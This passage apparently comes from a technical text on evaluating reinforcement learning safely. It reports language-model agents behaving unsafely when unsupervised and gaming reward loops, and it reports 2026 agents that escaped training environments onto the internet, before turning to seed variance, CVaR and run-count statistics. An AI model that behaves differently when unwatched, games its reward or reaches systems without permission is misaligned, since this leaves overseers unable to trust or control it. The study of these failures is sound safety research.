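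That explanation fits the smaller models better than the largest. The 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward of 40 is about the maximum, so it can't have been punished much under supervision. It had probably learned to go round the tile when supervised and to cross it when not. More exploration wouldn't correct that, because the observed reward favours crossing an unsupervised tile.

Boat Race raises the same doubt. The agent is meant to complete laps of a track, but it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to do this, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task had an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. Even if the trained models had tried full laps, their observed reward would have risen by only about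 2, so training would have favored laps only weakly.

Island Navigation is a cleaner test of exploration because its observed reward also measures safety. The agent has to reach a goal without entering the water. Most models mistook water for the goal. Drowning ended the episode early and avoided the penalty for each further step, so it looked better than wandering. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal. In the fourth task, which moves the obstacles after training, models of all sizes learned to do well.

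Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies on the smaller models. Judging individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference, and neither did showing the model ten past steps instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the unsafe strategy in Absent Supervisor. A small bonus for randomness had no useful effect, and a bonus ten times larger made the models produce incoherent text. Çağatan and Zhao did not try a risk-seeking objective. It might help in Island Navigation, because a lucky attempt that reached the goal would count for more, but in Absent Supervisor it would probably reinforce the shortcut.

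### The training pauses of 2026

A gridworld agent can't damage anything outside its grid, but in 2026 some agents in training and testing reached systems outside their environments. In July, OpenAI found that agents it was testing had got into another company's systems, and it paused training for two weeks. On 20 September, a model in training and evaluation reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It resumed in October with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced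 security, no internet access*). These incidents show that a model's attempts can do harm before anyone deploys it, but not that a particular training objective was to blame.

Between the second pause and the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company's long-term aim is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI also applies the idea to training, and acknowledges that making these arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

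The theorems in earlier sections guarantee a result if their assumptions hold, and they remain true even if a particular system violates those assumptions. The people who write a safety case have to argue that the assumptions do hold for their system, using tests, records and judgement. A safety case that assumed the agent had no network access would have failed after the September incident. A theorem with the same assumption would still have been true, but it would no longer have applied to that agent.

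OpenAI's guidelines include safeguards against such failures. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected training if a new finding undermines the safety case. A safety case needs a dissenting report, unlike a theorem, because it is much harder to check than a proof. As Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

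## Measuring how much training runs differ

The tests in a safety case examine particular policies, each produced by one training run. Another run of the same program can end differently, so a single run gives a misleading picture of the algorithm. With the same code, settings and city, the greedy delivery robot settles on the safe route in at least 43 per cent of runs because of an early crash, and in most of the others it keeps taking the risky one.

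### What a seed changes

A seed fixes the sequence of pseudo-random numbers that a program uses. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), Reveron-Fonseca trained small agents 188 times on simulated grid maps. The seed set the network's initial weights, the order of the training maps, and the random numbers used to choose the agent's actions. Repeating a run with the same seed reproduced the final weights bit for bit.

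That worked on a laptop's ordinary processor, but exact repetition is often impractical on graphics processors, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to plan for the variation instead. In a simulator, a seed can fix which trips end in a crash, but on a real street it fixes only the robot's own random choices, so two runs with the same seed diverge at the first crash that happens in only one of them.

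As Reveron-Fonseca recounts, Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that results in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, can change with the random seed and implementation details.

Language models have the same problem. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They scored it on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives speaking and staying silent equal weight. The model scored 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training with a reward for correct decisions, and 0.549 with a reward that also favoured reliance on the model's own written reasoning. When they repeated training on one objective with several seeds, the scores varied by as much as these three differ, so they treat the three results as indistinguishable.

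### Four sources of spread

Scores vary between training runs. They also vary within a run, because the policy changes as it learns and sometimes gets worse. After training, the policy stays fixed, but its episodes still differ, just as a robot's risky trips can end differently. An evaluation uses a limited number of episodes, so a policy's measured score differs from its true score.

Running more evaluation episodes makes the estimate of a policy's average performance more precise, but it doesn't reduce the variation between that policy's episodes or between training runs.

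Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes and is tested on 36 episodes. Its measured success rate has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 36), or 5 percentage points. If the true success rates of different runs also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(25 + 25) = 7.1 points. With 900 test episodes per run, the standard deviation of the measured rates would be 5.1 points, close to the true value.

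Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that a test set was too small to compare versions of a search agent reliably. One version answered 66.7 per cent of about 36 trivia questions correctly, but only 55.6 per cent of a set of 500. On the larger set, the apparent lead that Verma had been using to choose between versions disappeared.

Reveron-Fonseca separated evaluation noise from real differences between runs by evaluating the final policies of 60 runs three more times with new random numbers. The runs used two networks, one with memory and one without, with 30 seeds each. Evaluation noise accounted for 16 per cent of the variance in final success rate between runs of the network with memory and 37 per cent for the network without, so most of the variance came from real differences between runs.

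The result was very different for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had learned the task, defined as at least 75 per cent success at two checks in a row. Evaluation noise made up 76 per cent of the variance in this verdict, and replaying the same saved policies changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Judging a policy safe because its cost stays below 25, as on the CRAX benchmark, is also sensitive to evaluation noise when the true cost is close to 25.

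### Width and tail

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measures that separate most of these sources. For each source, they measure the width of the distribution with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and its bad tail with CVaR, which earlier sections applied to returns.

| Where the spread arises | Width | Bad tail |
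|---|---|---|
| Between runs | Interquartile range of the runs' scores, after smoothing each learning curve | CVaR of the final scores |
| Within a run | Interquartile range of the changes between evaluations, in a sliding window | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of the drawdown |
| Between episodes of one policy | Interquartile range of the returns | CVaR of the returns |

Drawdown, a term from finance, is how far the current score is below the highest score so far. Suppose ten successive evaluations of a run give 20, 50, 80, 76, 72, 68, 64, 60, 85 and 90. The largest drop between neighbouring evaluations is only 4, but the drawdown reaches 20. An alarm set to go off when the score drops by 10 between neighbouring evaluations would miss the policy losing a quarter of its performance. Drawdown is more useful for an agent that is learning with real customers.

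Drawdown also depends on how often the operator evaluates. If the operator skipped every second evaluation, the scores from the same run would be 20, 80, 72, 64 and 85, and the largest drawdown would be 16. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing drawdowns only between runs with the same evaluation schedule. When they applied their measures to well-known algorithms, those with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

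The measures for episodes can mislead when disasters are rare. On the risky route 95 per cent of trips return 3, so the interquartile range is zero, just as it is on the safe route. Chan and colleagues also define CVaR by the shortcut described earlier, which gives the wrong value for the risky route. To correct this with 1,000 episodes, the evaluator should sort the returns and average the lowest 100, even if other returns tie with some of them.

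A similar difficulty affects *Beyond Expected Return*, by Flageat, Lim and Cully. They compare a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85 per cent of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest with one that cooks a decent breakfast every day. The two have the same mean return, but most people would prefer the second. To account for this preference, Flageat et al. subtract a multiple of the spread from the mean. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the returns from their median.

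On the risky route, more than half of the returns equal the median, so this deviation is zero and so is the penalty, whatever the multiple. The penalty would also miss the burnt eggs if every good breakfast scored the same. If the penalty used the standard deviation instead, any multiple above 0.17 would make the delivery robot choose the safe route. Medians and quartiles are popular because a few extreme values don't distort them, but that makes them a poor choice when the extreme values are accidents.

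The median deviation does reveal large differences where outcomes vary more smoothly. Flageat and colleagues ran each trained policy 256 times on a simulated four-legged robot with noisy actions. Policies from two standard algorithms had deviations above 100, while those from an evolutionary method had a deviation below 1. The evolutionary method's consistency seems to have lowered its mean return.

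### Eight runs, one of them bad

Suppose eight runs end with scores of 10, 85, 88, 90, 91, 92, 93 and 95. The table compares common summaries of these scores with the same summaries when the worst score is 80 instead of 10.

| Statistic | Worst run scores 10 | Worst run scores 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.5 | 89.25 |
| Median | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Interquartile mean | 90.25 | 90.25 |
| Interquartile range | 5.0 | 5.0 |
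| CVaR of the worst quarter | 47.5 | 82.5 |

The interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest, here 88, 90, 91 and 92. Agarwal and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for comparing algorithms, because with few runs a single unusual one can move the mean by more than the difference under study. In the example, one run moves the mean by almost 9 points. They also found that several well-known improvements on a set of Atari games disappeared or reversed once uncertainty was taken into account. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that comparing plain scores from five runs per game made a useless change look like an improvement more than half the time. Without a significance test, an error rate near one half is unsurprising, because one of two identical algorithms will nearly always score higher.

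The interquartile mean is a good choice for deciding which algorithm usually learns better, but it leaves out the worst runs, which matter most for safety. Two of the eight runs could score 0 and the interquartile mean would still be 90.25. An operator who trains a new policy every month would then deploy a useless or dangerous one about three times a year, and could not have predicted this from the published figure.

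CVaR across runs does reflect the failure, but it is reliable only with many runs. In the example, it is calculated from two scores. If one run in eight fails on average, an experiment with eight runs has a 34 per cent chance of containing no failures, and its CVaR would then look excellent.

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) used 25 runs per setting and 1,000 evaluation episodes, which is more than is usual in the field. Even so, the worst 5 per cent of runs is only about one run, compared with 50 episodes for the worst 5 per cent of episodes.

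The agents in this study defend a simulated computer network. Simple rewards, such as +1 whenever no machine is compromised, made training much steadier over time than rewards that add up many penalties. One simple reward, which penalised only the loss of the whole network, also gave steady training but produced poor agents, so a narrow spread is a good sign only if the scores are also good.

To compare rewards with different scales, Bates and colleagues subtract a mean from each run's score and divide by a standard deviation before they take the interquartile range. The standard deviation should not come from the same set of runs, because a failed run can inflate it. In the example above, the standard deviation is 28.7 with the failed run and 4.8 if that run scores 80. The adjusted range would be 0.17 with the failure and 1.03 without it, so the failure would make training look six times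 more consistent.

### Why exploration produces bad runs

Some bad runs come from programming errors or unlucky initial weights, but exploration produces them even when everything works as designed. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied rules for repeated single choices whose average regret grows as slowly as possible, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds T. Some versions of optimism and of posterior sampling achieve this. Fan and Glynn proved that in a wide range of problems such rules have a very heavy tail of regret:

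P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x,

up to slowly changing factors, for large x up to a fixed fraction of T. Ignoring constants, one run in 100 has a regret above 100, and one in 1,000 has a regret above 1,000. The average of the squared regret grows at least roughly in proportion to T. With 10,000 rounds, the mean regret is therefore on a scale of log(10,000) = 9, while its standard deviation is on a scale of √10,000 = 100.

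The most likely cause is the hot stove effect, which occurs when the best action gives poor early rewards. It severely impairs learning in a small share of runs rather than slowing every run a little.

The expected regret can also grow as a power of T if the best action's rewards are noisier than the algorithm assumes, and almost in proportion to T if there is enough extra noise. The risky route has this combination of a higher mean return and far noisier returns than the alternative.

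More exploration makes the tail of the regret distribution thinner, but it also increases regret in ordinary runs. If an optimistic algorithm explores 1 + b times as much, the probability of a regret above x falls to about x^−(1+b). With b = 1, a regret above 100 would occur in about one run in 10,000, compared with one in 100 when b = 0. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) reports that Simchi-Levi and co-authors later designed rules that keep the average regret near its worst-case optimum while making very large regrets exponentially unlikely.

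When exploration is dangerous, getting training runs to agree requires more harm in each run. Suppose the delivery robot must complete a fixed number of risky trips before it compares averages. After 50 such trips, the risky route still looks worse than the safe one in 10 per cent of runs, and the expected number of crashes per run is 2.5. After 200 trips, the risky route looks worse in only 1.2 per cent of runs, but the expected number of crashes rises to 10.

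Khodadadian and Moharrami extended the analysis to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm is a standard optimistic one, except that its bonus grows with K^α instead of the usual logarithm of K. Here K is the number of episodes, and α is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the level of CVaR. With 10,000 episodes and α = 0.5, K^α is 100 and the logarithm is 9.2.

Earlier guarantees mostly bounded the regret at one chosen probability, while the new theorem bounds the whole tail of the regret distribution. For x above a baseline, the probability that the regret exceeds x falls at least as fast as the tail of a bell curve, until it reaches a floor of roughly exp(−K^α). Raising α lowers the floor but raises both the baseline and the bound on the average regret.

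The theorem assumes a fixed gap between the best action in each state and the others, and its constants are large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, a gap of 0.1, α = 0.25 and the bonus's other setting at 1, the baseline exceeds the highest possible regret for about the first 360 million episodes. So the result supports more exploration as a way to avoid disastrous runs, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how many disastrous runs to expect.

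A risk-averse objective does not solve this problem. An agent that maximises the CVaR of its return can still learn the wrong policy in some of its runs, because this objective concerns the bad episodes of a policy. The bad runs of an algorithm appear in the tail of the regret.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two methods each have n runs, and the scores of each have a standard deviation of σ between seeds. The difference between their averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). A standard test calls the difference significant if it exceeds z₁ of these standard deviations, where z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent. To detect a true difference Δ with probability 0.8, Δ has to lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold. So

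Δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n), which gives n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ².

The constant 2(z₁ + z₂)² is 15.7, and rounding up gives the following numbers.

| True gain | Runs per method if σ is 5 points | Runs per method if σ is 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 4 |
| 3 points | 44 | 11 |
| 2 points | 99 | 25 |
| 1 point | 393 | 99 |

Because the formula uses a normal approximation, it slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when n is small. A t-test needs 17 runs where the table gives 16. The risk-seeking method for language models in the previous section gained about 2 points over GRPO on first attempts. If single runs there varied by 5 points, detecting a gain of that size would take about 100 runs of each method. If they varied by 1 point, four runs of each would be enough. A paper should therefore report the spread between runs as well as the gain.

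Verma, who uses the same formula, stresses that σ has to be the spread between independent runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test questions. Reducing σ saves a great deal of computing because the number of runs needed, n, depends on σ². In one of Verma's comparisons, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format cut σ to about a third, and the number of runs needed for the same claim fell from 56 to about 7.

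Another way to reduce the number of runs is to train both methods on the same seeds and analyse the difference in score for each seed. The number of seeds needed is then (z₁ + z₂)²V/Δ², where V is the variance of that difference. This helps only if seeds that give one method a high score tend to give the other a high score too. That tendency was weak in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment. The scores of the two networks had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the difference between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points. The published seed counts imply about 11.7 for the paired runs.

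Detecting a gap of 10 points in the final success rate takes 11 seeds, and detecting a gap of 5 takes 43. Far more are needed if each run gets only a yes-or-no verdict on whether it learned the task. Detecting a 10-point difference in how often runs learn it then takes 93 seeds, or 46 if three further evaluations replace the single one. A verdict discards how close each run came, so average cost is better for comparing two methods than a count of safe runs.

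More seeds cannot make up for too few test environments. Measuring the gap between the two networks to within 5 points takes 21 seeds on a fixed set of 64 maps. If the claim is about new maps, it takes 178 seeds, and adding maps would be much more efficient.

A clear difference also doesn't establish its cause. The network with memory beat the smaller network without it by 25 points and was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds. But when Reveron-Fonseca gave a clock to a memory-free network of equal size, it came within 3.3 points of the network with memory. Most of the apparent benefit of memory had come from information about how much time was left in the episode.

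*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the spread before choosing the final number of seeds. This is sensible, but ten scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Even when scores follow a bell curve, the true value can be 1.8 times the estimate, and the study would then need 3.3 times as many runs as planned.

Occasional failures can greatly increase the number of runs needed to compare methods. For the eight scores in the example, the formula gives 516 runs per method to detect a 5-point gain. If the failed run is excluded, it gives 7. In such cases, it is easier to measure separately how often runs fail and how well the successful ones perform.

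To measure how the number of seeds affects results on CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. They then checked how far the 95 per cent confidence interval extended on either side of the average. It extended by about 90 per cent of the average with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Beyond five, each additional seed narrowed the interval by less. With ten seeds, the figure was about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks and 30 per cent on the hardest, where an agent sometimes fails to learn anything useful.

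On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar results. This is common. If one run in eight fails, three runs will all succeed about two-thirds of the time, and their narrow interval will not reflect the failures that would appear in more runs.

Five seeds are also too few for some tests to reach significance. An exact paired test, such as Reveron-Fonseca's, compares the average difference with the averages produced by every way of flipping the signs of the individual differences. Five pairs allow only 32 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test therefore needs at least six pairs to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if one method does much better on every seed.

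### When no run has gone wrong

Safety claims often take the form "no run violated the limit". The zero-failure calculation for single trips also applies to complete training runs. Ten clean runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a violation in up to 26 per cent of runs, since 0.74^10 is just under 0.05.

The limit is 14 per cent after 20 clean runs and 5 per cent after 59. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, trained 50 seeds. Where all 50 succeeded, their 95 per cent interval for a new seed's chance of success still starts at 92.9 per cent. (It is a two-sided interval. The one-sided calculation used here gives 94.2.)

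The real race cars described in the section on safe sets stayed within their cost limits in all five runs with one algorithm and all three with the other. By this calculation, the share of runs with violations could still be as high as 45 per cent for the first algorithm and 63 per cent for the second.

Running more test episodes does not strengthen a claim about other training runs. Suppose ten runs produce ten policies, and each policy completes 1,000 test episodes without a crash. The 10,000 clean episodes are strong evidence that these ten policies are safe on average under the test conditions, but they do not improve on the 26 per cent bound for an eleventh run. Similarly, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies language models trained on random rewards, notes that its 200 test questions are not 200 independent training runs.

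The right measure depends on the operator's plans. If a single finished policy will be deployed unchanged, the operator should test it on as many episodes as possible and can ignore the other runs. If the agent will be retrained regularly, or if training itself can do harm, the safety claim covers future runs, and each past run counts as one sample.

Choosing the best of several runs brings back the bias of choosing and evaluating a policy on the same episodes. If ten policies are equally good and each measured score has a random error of 5 points, the highest score will exceed the true score by 7.7 points on average. The operator may still deploy the top-scoring policy, but should test it again on new episodes and report the new score.

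Changing the seed also leaves many things unchanged, such as the simulator's errors or the robot's brakes. The limit of 26 per cent holds for new seeds under the same conditions, but the true rate could be higher if those conditions change.

### A checklist for reports

1. Say whether the claim concerns one finished policy, a training method or a comparison between methods.
2. State what the seeds control, what else varied between runs, and whether the same seed reproduces the same result.
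3. Explain how you chose the number of runs, and fix that number, the main measure and any safety threshold before seeing results.
4. List the final score of every run that started, including those that failed or that someone stopped early.
5. Next to any mean or interquartile mean, give the worst run and the CVaR across runs, with the number of runs in the tail.
6. Report harm during training for each run separately, with the largest drop, the largest drawdown and the evaluation schedule.
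7. For finished policies, give the number of test episodes and the number of disasters, and compute CVaR by sorting the returns.
8. If you ran many comparisons, report them all and correct for their number. Twenty tests of useless changes have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result if the tests are independent.
9. Test any policy or checkpoint that you selected for its high score again, on episodes and environments that played no part in the selection.
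10. Instead of "no violations", write "no violations in 10 runs, so up to 26 per cent of runs at 95 per cent confidence", and name the conditions under which those runs took place.
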